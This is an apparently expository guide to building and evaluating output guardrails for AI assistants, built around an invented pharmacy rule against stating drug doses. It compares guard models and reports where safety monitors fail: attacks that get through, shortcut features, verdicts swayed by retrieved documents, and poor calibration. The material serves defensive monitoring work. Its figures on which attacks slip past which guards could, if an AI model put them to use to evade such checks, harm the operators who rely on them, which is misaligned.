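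WildGuard's 90.2% recall for the GDPR overstates how well it performed. Its F1 score was 66.4%, which implies a precision of roughly 53%. A guard that flagged everything would have had a precision of about 50%, because half of the examples in the test set were unsafe. Granite Guardian's precision works out at about 70%.

Performance varied between rules even on a single platform. For Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 was 71.5% for hate speech and 27.3% for people misrepresenting their identity. Across the social media tests, misses were more common than false positives, with average precision of about 70% and average recall of about 48%.

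A guard trained on violence and hate speech will probably pass the pharmacy's "half a tablet twice a day" because nothing in it is harmful. The pharmacy could train its own guard or use a model that accepts a new rule without retraining.

### Guards that take a written policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with 20 and 120 billion weights. The operator supplies a policy and the text to classify, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If the pharmacy decides that daily maximums no longer count as doses, it only has to edit the policy.

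The model was still competitive in 2026. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared guards on five public safety tests and a sixth test using policies from 20 categories that they had kept out of their own model's training. (Their model has the same name as Feng and colleagues' guard but is a different system.) The average below covers all six tests.

| Model | Average F1 | F1 on the held-out policies | Seconds per example |
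|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.6% | 73.7% | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning effort | 90.5% | 86.7% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium | 90.0% | 86.6% | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high | 82.0% | 77.7% | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general model | 90.3% | 88.8% | 3.9 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard policies only | 90.3% | 88.2% | 7.5 |

Llama Guard 3 did much better on these unfamiliar policies than most guards did on the EU laws in POLY-GUARD. But Kazemi Rad and colleagues derived their policies from public safety datasets, so the policies probably resemble the harms that ordinary guards already cover, while a pharmacy's rule about doses is less similar to those harms.

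The general model matched the specialised ones, so a pharmacy that already has access to a capable model may not need a separate guard. More reasoning didn't help either, and the drop at high effort may come from unfinished answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b, the general model from which OpenAI made the smaller safeguard, used up its token allowance at high effort in about 20% of cases and gave no verdict.

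A model that receives a policy may still base its verdict on something else. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by taking examples that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the right verdict. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to take written policies, switched to "safe" only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched 64% of the time, and 82% when it reasoned first. Deleting the whole policy lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points, so the models did use the policy, but they did not reliably apply it rule by rule.

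Changing the order of the rules also affected the verdicts. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% with the original order to an average of 74.2% across three others, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%. DynaGuard's training as a guard model may have taught it which kinds of content usually break rules, and made it rely less on the rule it is given.

The pharmacy can run a version of this test in an afternoon by replacing the dose rule with an unrelated one, such as a rule against quoting competitors' prices, and running the guard on "500 mg three times a day". If the guard still reports a violation, it is probably reacting to medical advice in general. Such a guard may catch many doses, but it will also flag "You can take amoxicillin with or without food".

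### Four designs in one company

In *Persona Guardrail*, engineers at Uber compare four options for agents that serve the company's customers: an embedding search, a fine-tuned classifier, a language model with a written policy, and a hybrid that uses the embedding search for clear cases and a language model for the rest. They rate the embedding search as the fastest but low on classification performance, and it takes a lot of work to maintain because every agent needs its own up-to-date examples. The fine-tuned classifier did well on agents in its training data and worse on new ones. The hybrid and the language model were both rated high on classification, but the hybrid required running two systems, so Uber chose the language model alone.

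These ratings apply to a company with many agents that change often. A pharmacy with one assistant and one stable rule would have less trouble keeping its examples up to date, and a fine-tuned classifier might suit it better than it suited Uber.

In choosing a model, Uber had to trade off blocking legitimate requests against letting attacks through. It selected Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The model approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests, while the smallest candidate approved as few as 49%. But it also let through 15% of a general set of attacks, more than any of the other four candidates. Uber cared a lot about speed and about not blocking legitimate customers. The pharmacy might prefer a stricter model, because a needless rewrite only sends a customer to the label.

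The engineers then kept the model fixed and varied the text that described each agent's job. They used messages to and from four invented agents, which handled office work, Slack, banking and travel.

| What the model received | Out-of-scope messages caught | Attacks caught | Permitted messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 57.3% | 92.6% | 3.7% |
| A list of what is permitted | 83.3% | 96.8% | 3.7% |
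| The same list, reworded after a review of its errors | 93.5% | 97.0% | 3.6% |
| A list of what is forbidden | 14.5% | 87.2% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 96.8% | 99.2% | 8.2% |

The list of forbidden things did badly on out-of-scope messages because nobody can list everything a travel agent shouldn't discuss. The test also favours the permitted list, since the engineers used that list to label the messages. The difficulty of listing everything forbidden matters less to the pharmacy, whose rule forbids one thing that can be described. The gain from rewording is more relevant, because if the trigger misses "a capful before bed", the pharmacy can add capfuls to the definition and try again without training anything.

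### Scoring the whole reply

Most guard models are trained to read a conversation and predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Training corrects only that prediction, so the guard can learn any feature that separates the two groups in the training data. Researchers call such a feature a *shortcut* when it doesn't reflect what the label means. If every dose in the pharmacy's training set contains "mg", the guard may learn to detect "mg". It would then miss "half a tablet twice a day" and flag a quoted drug label, as the regular expression did.

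Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, propose a detector that reverses the problem. LLaDA-Guard measures how well each label predicts the reply. It uses a *masked diffusion* language model, which can fill in hidden words anywhere in a text from the words on both sides. To judge a reply, the detector does the following:

1. It attaches the label "unsafe" to the conversation and hides about 15% of the reply's tokens, chosen at random.
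2. It records the probability that the model gives to each hidden token, takes logarithms, adds them up and scales the total to the length of the full reply.
3. It repeats this with the label "safe".
4. It averages over three random choices of hidden tokens and subtracts the "safe" result from the "unsafe" one.

The result estimates

$$s=\log p(\text{reply}\mid\text{question},\text{unsafe})-\log p(\text{reply}\mid\text{question},\text{safe}).$$

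The detector flags the reply if *s* is positive, which means the reply is more likely under the label "unsafe" than under the other label. If the two labels are equally likely before the reply is seen, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the reply is unsafe is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>).

Suppose the pharmacy trained such a detector with the labels "dose" and "no dose", and each word is one token. "Take half a tablet twice a day" has seven words, and each random choice hides one of them. In this invented example, the model gives "half" a probability of 0.10 under "dose" and 0.05 under "no dose". It gives "twice" 0.30 and 0.20, and "a" 0.90 under both. The differences in logarithms are 0.69, 0.41 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.37, by the seven words gives *s* ≈ 2.6, or a probability of about 93% for "dose". The score combines evidence from several words, so it can be high even though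 the sentence doesn't contain "mg".

Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples, both to tell the labels apart and to predict the text given the correct label. Its average F1 on six public tests was 84.9%, close to WildGuard's 84.8%. It passed 87.9% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito", compared with 77.0% for WildGuard and 80.2% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3 passed more, 94.8%, but had a lower average F1 of 78.1%. LLaDA-Guard's scores are also better calibrated, meaning closer to true probabilities, and the team used them to choose which words to replace when rewriting prompts.

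To look for shortcuts, the researchers fed the guards prompts a little at a time and tracked the probability of "unsafe". One prompt asked for "credit card details", and variants moved the phrase or tested whether the guards took the card's fictional owner into account. With conventional guards, the probability often jumped to nearly 1 when the phrase appeared, and moving the phrase could reverse the final verdict. With LLaDA-Guard, the probability rose more gradually. But a jump is sometimes correct, as in "The usual adult dose is 500 mg three times a day", where the verdict should change at the amount.

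Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 10.6% of harmless prompts that contained three words typical of attacks, while Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5% and LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Granite Guardian flagged only 1.8% of harmless prompts with one such word, so having more of these words seems to have made a flag more likely, regardless of what the prompt meant.

The researchers also placed the harmful part of a prompt at the beginning, middle or end, and added harmless filler. Several conventional guards became much less accurate when the harmful part came early in a long prompt, but LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best score. At the pharmacy, a conventional guard might catch "half a tablet twice a day" in a short reply but miss it when three paragraphs about side effects follow, so the pharmacy's test set should include long replies that open with a dose.

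This method takes more computing time than a conventional guard, which evaluates the text once to produce a one-word verdict. With three choices of hidden tokens under each of two labels, it evaluates the text six times.

### The question and the documents around a reply

An output rule applies to the reply, but the guard usually also receives the prompt, which can wrongly change its verdict. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard and 6.0 for LLaDA-Guard. It rose by 0.4 points for NemoGuard and not at all for ShieldGemma. Both are conventional guards with separate instructions for judging prompts and replies.

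A guard with this fault might flag "Please ask the pharmacist" because the customer had asked "How much amoxicillin should I take?" The pharmacy can use a guard with separate instructions for replies, and test it by pairing the same reply with different questions. Withholding the question wouldn't solve the problem, because the guard needs it to classify replies such as "Yes, two of those, morning and evening".

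Retrieved documents cause similar trouble. Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. If the operator sends the guard the whole prompt, the guard sees those documents too. She et al. collected 54,179 replies to harmful questions and had five models judge each reply twice, once with only the question and once with five Wikipedia passages added. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average, and in about 15% for gpt-oss-20b.

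The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong, so the passages made roughly 5% of all verdicts wrong and corrected roughly 3%. Adding a single passage caused most of the damage, and adding more made little difference. For four of the five models, random passages changed slightly fewer verdicts than relevant ones.

The two remedies tested did not help much. Telling the guard to ignore the documents partly reduced the changes for all five models. High reasoning effort lowered the rate for gpt-oss-120b by about 1.5 percentage points.

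Extra context sometimes helps. When Kang and colleagues compared single messages with conversations about computer code and cybersecurity, most guards did better on the conversations. Earlier turns can clarify what a message means, whereas an encyclopedia passage mostly adds irrelevant text.

Retrieved documents are a particular problem for a pharmacy because patient leaflets are full of doses. A guard might wrongly flag "The leaflet explains how to take it" because of a number in the leaflet, or wrongly allow "half a tablet twice a day" because the leaflet contains the same words. The simplest precaution is to leave the leaflet out of the guard's input. The input still has to include whether the medicine is prescription-only, but ordinary software can look this up in the catalogue and add it as one line.

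### Using two triggers together

The pharmacy could also run a regular expression alongside a guard model and rewrite the reply if either fires. Suppose that, of 50 replies with doses, the guard misses 5 and the expression misses 15. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 50 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.5 replies on average. But their errors probably aren't independent, because phrases like "one with breakfast" are hard for both, so the true figure could be close to 5. The pharmacy would also rewrite every reply that either trigger wrongly flags, including every reply about 10 mg tablets in stock.

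Requiring both to fire would remove many of those false positives, but "half a tablet twice a day" would always get through because the expression never matches it. The pharmacy could instead narrow the expression, for example to match "take" followed closely by a number and "mg". It would then rarely fire on a stock reply, and it would still catch some plainly written doses that the guard missed in a long answer.

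## Setting the threshold and testing the rule

Most replies from the pharmacy's assistant state no dose, so a trigger that rarely flags one by mistake can still produce more false positives than correct flags. Suppose a large chain runs the assistant, which writes 1,000,000 replies a day, and 0.5% of them break the dose rule. The trigger catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. All figures for this chain are invented.

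| Replies per day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Do not break it | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 4,500 out of 24,400, or 18.4%, so about four in five rewrites are needless. Precision was 75% in the earlier example with 1,000 replies, mainly because 5% of those replies stated a dose, ten times the share here. The trigger in that example was hardly better. It had the same recall and wrongly flagged 1.6% of permitted replies.

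If π is the share of replies that break the rule, *R* is the recall and *F* is the share of permitted replies that the trigger flags, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

People who judge a test by *R* and *F* alone commit the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. Operators rarely know π exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range. With a recall of 90%, the chain's range might look like this:

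| Share of replies that break the rule | Precision if *F* = 2% | Precision if *F* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70.3% | 95.9% |
| 1% | 31.3% | 82.0% |
| 0.5% | 18.4% | 69.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 31.1% |

For at least half of all flags to be correct, *R*/*F* must be at least (1 − π)/π. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates this minimum as 99 for tools that predict violence when 1% of cases are positive. At the chain's 0.5%, the minimum is 199, but the ratio for the chain's trigger is 45. To reach 199 with the same recall, the trigger's false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.45%.

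Rarity can also change which of two triggers an operator should prefer. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are AI-generated, an ensemble of detectors has a precision of 13%, against 57% for a single detector, because it produces 9.4 times as many false positives.

Catching a reply doesn't yet fix it. If 90% of rewrites remove the dose, the chain repairs 4,050 of the 4,500 flagged violations. The other 450 reach customers along with the 500 misses, which leaves 950 of the original 5,000, an 81% reduction. This is just the recall multiplied by the success rate, so a perfect rewriter would still leave 500 violations, and so would a perfect trigger. (The chain needs something other than the trigger to measure the success rate, since a rewrite can fool the trigger without removing the dose.)

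### A threshold from costs

Whether 19,900 needless rewrites a day are too many depends on how much harm they do. Let *C*<sub>false</sub> be the cost of changing a permitted reply, *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of a violation that reaches the customer, and *r* the chance that a rewrite works. Suppose a reply breaks the rule with probability *p*. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>. Changing it costs *C*<sub>false</sub> if the reply was permitted, and *C*<sub>miss</sub> if it wasn't and the rewrite fails. Changing it is therefore cheaper when

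$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}+p(1-r)\,C_{\text{miss}}<p\,C_{\text{miss}},$$

which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+r\,C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Suppose a needless light edit does 1 unit of harm, because the customer only has to look at the label, and a dose that gets through does 50. With *r* = 0.9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 45), or 2.2%, so the chain should edit some replies that are probably fine.

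A refusal removes the whole answer, so a needless one might cause a loss of 10 units. The fixed refusal message can't contain a dose, so *r* is 1 and the threshold rises to 10/60, or 16.7%. For a milder rule, where a violation causes a loss of only 5 units, the thresholds would rise to 18.2% for editing and 66.7% for refusing.

With the same loss assigned to each outcome, the day's 5,000 violations total 250,000 units if there is no rule. Light edits reduce the total to 67,400, of which needless edits account for 19,900. Refusing every flagged reply would reduce it only to 224,000. A precision of 18.4% is therefore tolerable for light edits, but refusals need a stricter threshold.

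The formula counts the harm from a change only when the reply was permitted. But a refusal also removes the useful parts of a reply that did contain a dose. If every refusal does 10 units of harm, the threshold becomes 10/50, or 20%. These harm values are guesses, and pharmacists may disagree about them by a factor of ten. The chain can try several values and check whether the threshold moves enough to matter.

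### Is the score a probability?

The formula needs a real probability, but a trigger's score may not be one. A trigger is *calibrated* if 20% of the replies it scores at 0.2 break the rule, and likewise for every other score.

The base rate matters here too. The earlier LLaDA-Guard-style score of *s* ≈ 2.6 for "Take half a tablet twice a day" means a 93% chance of a dose only if replies with and without doses are equally common. At the chain, the odds of a dose before reading the reply are 5 to 995. Multiplying them by e<sup>2.6</sup> ≈ 13.5 gives odds of about 0.068, or a probability of about 6.3%. Under the costs above, this justifies a light edit but not a refusal.

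*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far scores are from true probabilities. It sorts the scores into bins, compares the average score in each bin with what happened, and weights each gap by the number of replies in the bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed share}_b-\text{average score}_b\bigr|.$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 test replies have an average score of 0.05, and 3% of them break the rule. The other 100 have an average score of 0.90, and 60% of them break it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048. Published ECE figures for guard models are usually calculated the same way, but they compare the guard's confidence in its verdict, whether safe or unsafe, with how often the verdict was right.

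A low ECE doesn't make a trigger useful. A trigger that gave every reply at the chain a score of 0.005 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't separate replies that contain a dose from those that don't. ECE is also an average, so it can be low even when the error near the threshold is large.

Guard models tend to be overconfident. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on four sets of replies and found average expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 11.4% and 28.0%. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) also reports overconfidence in Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

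LLaDA-Guard is better calibrated on average. Lek and colleagues measured an average ECE of 0.0875 for it across seven test sets, against 0.1384 for the largest Qwen3Guard and 0.0951 for the older Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard was better calibrated than LLaDA-Guard on one set of replies, BeaverTails. LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranged from 0.019 to 0.160 depending on the test set, so the pharmacy can infer little from the average about calibration on its own traffic.

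Reasoning before the verdict seems to make it harder to set a useful threshold on the scores. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights on nine safety datasets. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, even though reasoning improved overall accuracy. In one case, a different model gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% after. When wrong verdicts have scores as extreme as correct ones, no threshold can separate them. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one.

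Asking the model to write its confidence works worse. Under the same 1% limit, Chegini and colleagues found that written confidence caught nothing on several datasets. The chain should instead read the probabilities of the verdict words, if the vendor provides them.

### Recalibrating the scores

*Temperature scaling* divides a score's log-odds by a number *T*, chosen using labelled examples. With *T* = 2, log-odds of 4 become 2, which lowers a score of 98% to 88%. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also correct for a different base rate.

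Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can both work well when the labelled examples resemble the traffic. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, temperature scaling cut the fast guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. In *NEXUS* (2026), Platt scaling cut the ECE of a risk scorer for AI agents from 8.5% to 1.3%, although the test had only 128 examples spread over 15 bins.

Calibrating a classifier on examples from another source can make its calibration worse. On one set of replies, Llama Guard 3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 11.1%. The error rose to 13.0% when Liu and colleagues chose the temperature on a different dataset, and fell to 8.6% when they used 100 examples from the same source as the replies. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier that was calibrated with Platt scaling on familiar data. On text from a new domain, its F1 averaged over categories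 was about 0.22. Setting a new threshold for each category raised this to 0.60, but the developers chose those thresholds on the test data, which inflates the result.

Another approach is to train the guard to output probabilities. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for partly written replies. The model finishes each opening 16 times, a judge model estimates how many of the endings are unsafe, and the guard learns to predict that share. On one dataset its ECE was 0.025, against 0.098 for the best competitor. However, the guard is calibrated to the judge's estimates, so any mistakes the judge makes carry over.

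Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so a trigger that ranks a harmless stock reply above one that gives a real dose will still do so afterwards. *ConformalGuard* (2026) adds that neither temperature scaling nor fitting a step function guarantees a particular false-positive rate at a given threshold.

### Starting from a false-positive budget

An operator who can't quantify how bad each kind of error is can decide how many false positives to accept and choose the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compare guards this way on their own benchmark. Their guard and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model, had almost the same F1 on user requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. An operator with a strict false-positive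 limit should compare triggers at that limit, because triggers with similar F1 at the default threshold can differ this much. Even a 5% limit would be loose for the chain, since it would allow 49,750 needless rewrites a day.

The false-positive budget holds only for traffic like the examples used to set the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set a detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, the detector flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model it protected. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. When the tasks changed, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's.

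Ovalle and colleagues therefore advise treating the default of 0.5 as a starting point and choosing the threshold on a labelled sample of one's own conversations. The chain should then test the threshold on different replies, because a threshold tends to look best on the data used to choose it. If it has few labels, it can follow *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), which divides the data into ten parts, chooses a threshold on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing.

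### Twenty rules at once

A false-positive rate that is acceptable for one rule may not be for twenty. If each rule wrongly flags 1% of clean replies, and the errors are independent, the share that at least one rule changes is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18.2\%.$$

Real errors overlap to some extent, so the total would fall between 1%, if all twenty rules flagged the same replies, and 20%, if they never overlapped. Some triggers' errors may be close to independent. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) combined WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, each set to flag 1% of harmless requests. Together they flagged 1.8%, compared with the 1.99% expected from independent errors. Tightening both thresholds to bring the pair back to 1% raised the number of missed requests from 108 to 163 out of 344.

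For twenty independent rules to flag no more than 1% of clean replies in total, each can flag only about 0.05%. Few triggers for a fuzzy category can do that without missing many replies they should catch, so each new rule should be useful enough to justify the needless rewrites it causes.

### What to test on

The chain needs separate test sets of violations, near misses and ordinary replies. The violations are for measuring recall and should include awkward wordings such as "a capful before bed". Pharmacists can collect more by asking the assistant about doses with the rule switched off. The near misses, such as "We stock atorvastatin in 10 mg and 20 mg tablets", show where the trigger fires on text that only resembles a dose. The chain can estimate how often customers will see a needless rewrite only from a random sample of ordinary replies.

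If a test set mixes near misses with ordinary traffic, the share of prompts flagged depends mostly on the proportion of each. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.06% of queries from ordinary collections of maths, programming and general questions, but 5.2% of the harmless but alarming prompts that Lek and colleagues used. Both rates are valid, but only the first resembles the rate in normal use.

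Two pharmacists should label each reply without seeing each other's answers or the trigger's score. They will disagree on some replies. The model-written labels behind *Iris Content Guard* matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests but only 83% of replies. High overall agreement isn't very reassuring when nearly every reply is clean, so the chain should check how often the pharmacists agree on the near misses.

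Small labelling errors matter a lot when violations are rare. Suppose the pharmacists read 1,000 random replies, five of which state a dose, and mislabel 1% of the clean ones as violations. That adds about ten false violations to the five real ones, so a perfect trigger would appear to have a recall of 33%. A third pharmacist should check every reply that anyone labels as a violation against the written definition.

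Misses are harder to find than false positives because they are scattered among 975,600 unflagged replies. Reading 3,000 of those at random would turn up one or two misses. Replies that score just below the threshold are a better place to look. With the fast guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the less confident half of the verdicts contained about 84% of the errors. The chain can read more of the replies near the threshold and give each less weight when it estimates the total number of misses. It should still read some low-scoring replies, since a trigger that doesn't recognize the word "capful" may give a very low score to a reply it should flag.

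### How many replies are enough?

The 90% recall in the earlier example was measured on only 50 violations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With 1,000 violations and the same recall, the interval would run from about 88% to 92%.

Precision is just as unstable in small tests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) evaluates a guard on 945 replies, of which 6.5% are harmful. Running the test a second way produced fifteen more false positives and one more miss, which lowered precision from 68.9% to 56.8%.

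The miss rate can be above zero even when a test finds no misses. If the true rate is *m*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent violations is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*. No misses in 3,000 violating replies therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. The same rule applies to false positives, so showing that a trigger flags less than 0.05% of clean replies, the target for the chain with twenty rules, takes about 6,000 clean replies with no flags.

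The replies have to be independent and typical of live traffic. If a developer fills 30 sentence templates with 100 drug names each, they get 3,000 replies but perhaps only 30 independent tests of wording, so the bound is closer to 10%.

### A trial that only logs

Before letting the rule change any replies, the chain can run it on live traffic, sending the original replies and recording what the rule would have done. It should log the score of every reply, including unflagged ones, so that it can try other thresholds later without repeating the trial. It should also store the proposed rewrites. These logs contain health information and need the same protection as the chain's other customer records.

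A reviewer who reads 400 randomly chosen flags could estimate a precision of 18.4% to within about four percentage points. One day produces far more flags than that, but sampling from a full week is better because customers may ask different questions at weekends.

Doses still reach customers during a logging trial, so it is a poor way to test a rule that prevents serious harm. In that case the chain can keep an existing rule active and log only what the new version would do differently. A logging trial also can't show how customers respond to a rewrite, and some may ask for the dose again.

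### Changes after launch

Updating the assistant's model can undo the trigger's calibration even if the trigger stays the same. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies written by Qwen and 39.4% on replies written by Zephyr. The samples were small (62 and 33 replies), but the ECE of other guards also varied a lot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in training, where a grading model's scores drift as the model it grades improves.

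Replacing the trigger also requires a new threshold. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six small models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that gave 2% false alarms differed more than threefold between them, and one model lost 28 points of F1 when run at another's threshold. The chain should therefore rerun its tests whenever the assistant's model, the trigger or the system prompt changes. If the vendor updates models without notice, the chain should ask for a fixed version or test on a schedule.

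The simplest measure to watch between tests is the *firing rate*, the share of all replies that the trigger flags. At the chain it starts at 2.44%. If it rises to 3.4%, the share of replies with doses may have risen from 0.5% to 1.6%, perhaps because a new model gives them more often. Or the trigger may now wrongly flag 3% of clean replies instead of 2%, perhaps because the shop has started listing tablet strengths in more answers. The chain would need to check the assistant in the first case and the trigger in the second, and it can only tell which has happened by labelling a fresh sample of flagged replies.

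A serious failure may barely change the firing rate. If a new model starts writing "one with breakfast" instead of "500 mg" and recall halves to 45%, the number of missed doses rises from 500 to 2,750 a day, but the firing rate falls only from 2.44% to 2.22% because most flags were false positives. A quiet weekend could cause a similar drop. The chain can catch the failure by asking the live assistant a fixed set of questions about doses every day and having pharmacists check the drafts that the trigger lets through.

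## Choosing how to change the text

Once the trigger flags a reply, the software has to send the customer something else. Suppose a customer asks whether to take tramadol, a prescription painkiller, with food, and the model drafts this:

> You can take tramadol with or without food. The usual adult dose is 50 mg every six hours. The maximum is 400 mg in 24 hours, because too much can cause seizures.

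The pharmacy's definition counts a daily maximum as a dose, so both amounts must be removed. But the customer should still learn that too much tramadol can cause seizures. The table shows seven actions, ordered roughly from least to most precise. The texts for regeneration and rewriting are only examples, because a model may write something different each time.

| Action | What the customer reads | What the customer loses |
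|---|---|---|
| Replace the reply with a fixed message | "I can't answer that here. Please ask the pharmacist." | Everything, including the answer about food |
| Delete each sentence that states a dose | "You can take tramadol with or without food." | The doses and the seizure warning |
| Mask each amount | "You can take tramadol with or without food. The usual adult dose is [removed] every six hours. Don't take more than [removed] in 24 hours, because too much can cause seizures." | The amounts |
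| Substitute a template for the sentences that state a dose | "You can take tramadol with or without food. The dose to take is on the label of your medicine, or you can ask the pharmacist." | The doses and the seizure warning |
| Append a warning | The whole draft, then "Ask the pharmacist before changing how you take your medicine." | Nothing, so both doses remain |
| Regenerate the reply | "Yes, you can take tramadol with food, which may help if it makes you feel sick." | Whatever the new draft happens to omit, here the seizure warning |
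| Have a model rewrite the reply | "You can take tramadol with or without food. Follow the dose on your label and never exceed it, because too much can cause seizures." | The amounts and the six-hour interval |

The pharmacy adopted the rule to keep customers from taking the wrong dose, but deleting the whole sentence removes a warning about taking too much, and the customer can't tell that anything is missing. Deleting only the figures and "mg" is no better, since it leaves "Don't take more than in hours, because too much can cause seizures."

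Deletion works better on single words. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes it as a baseline in a contest on removing toxic language, where a script deletes every word on a list and changes nothing else. A sentence often still makes sense after an insult is removed, but usually not after an amount is removed.

Masking keeps the grammar and the warning, and it shows the customer where information is missing so they can ask for it. A template reads better, but it has to fit the sentence around it. If the software replaces only the amounts with "the dose on your label", the customer reads "Don't take more than the dose on your label in 24 hours". The label gives the amount to take each time, so someone who needs four doses a day may take only one.

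Appending a warning can't enforce the dose rule, because the doses stay in the reply. It suits milder rules, such as one requiring every reply about side effects to mention the pharmacist.

Regenerating an answer without changing the prompt often fails, because the same question is likely to produce a dose again. If 80% of drafts for some question contain a dose, three independent new drafts will all contain one about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). *RAIL Guard* (2026), a system that scores outputs on eight dimensions of responsible AI, instead gives the rewriting model feedback on which dimensions the output failed and why. The pharmacy could likewise tell the model that its second and third sentences contain amounts.

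### Locating a span and rewriting it

A model can edit part of a reply by first locating the *span*, the stretch of text that needs to change, and then rewriting only that span. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tried this on literary style in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, using models from 2024. Eighteen professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers labelled each edit with one of seven flaws: cliché, needless exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording or inconsistent tense.

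The researchers then automated the process. A model read a paragraph, listed the flawed spans and gave each one a category. It then rewrote each span using a prompt for that category, which included a definition and 25 examples of writers' rewrites. Software put the replacements back into the paragraph.

Separate prompts make sense because the flaws need different repairs, such as simpler words for purple prose or more detail for a vague sentence. The pharmacy could likewise write a prompt for each category. The prompt for a usual dose would have the model point to the label, and the prompt for a daily maximum would have it keep the reason for the limit. If the assistant has confirmed a customer's figure, the model would remove the endorsement but could leave the figure.

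Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each paragraph without knowing which was which. Writer-edited versions had an average rank of 1.5, model-edited versions 2.0 and unedited versions 2.5. The models were good at simplifying purple prose but mostly failed to add specific detail. This is fairly encouraging for the dose rule, which mainly requires removing text.

For half of the 200 paragraphs in this test, the model rewrote spans that a writer had chosen, and for the other half it chose the spans itself. The average rank was 1.99 in both cases. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that rewriting, not detection, limits the quality of the result.

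That conclusion may not hold for output rules, because a reply with one dose left in it still breaks the rule, whereas a paragraph can read well with one cliché left in it. The researchers also scored detection by precision, which they measured as how much the model's spans overlapped with the writers'. Precision was 0.46 for the best models and 0.57 between writers. The pharmacy should measure recall as well.

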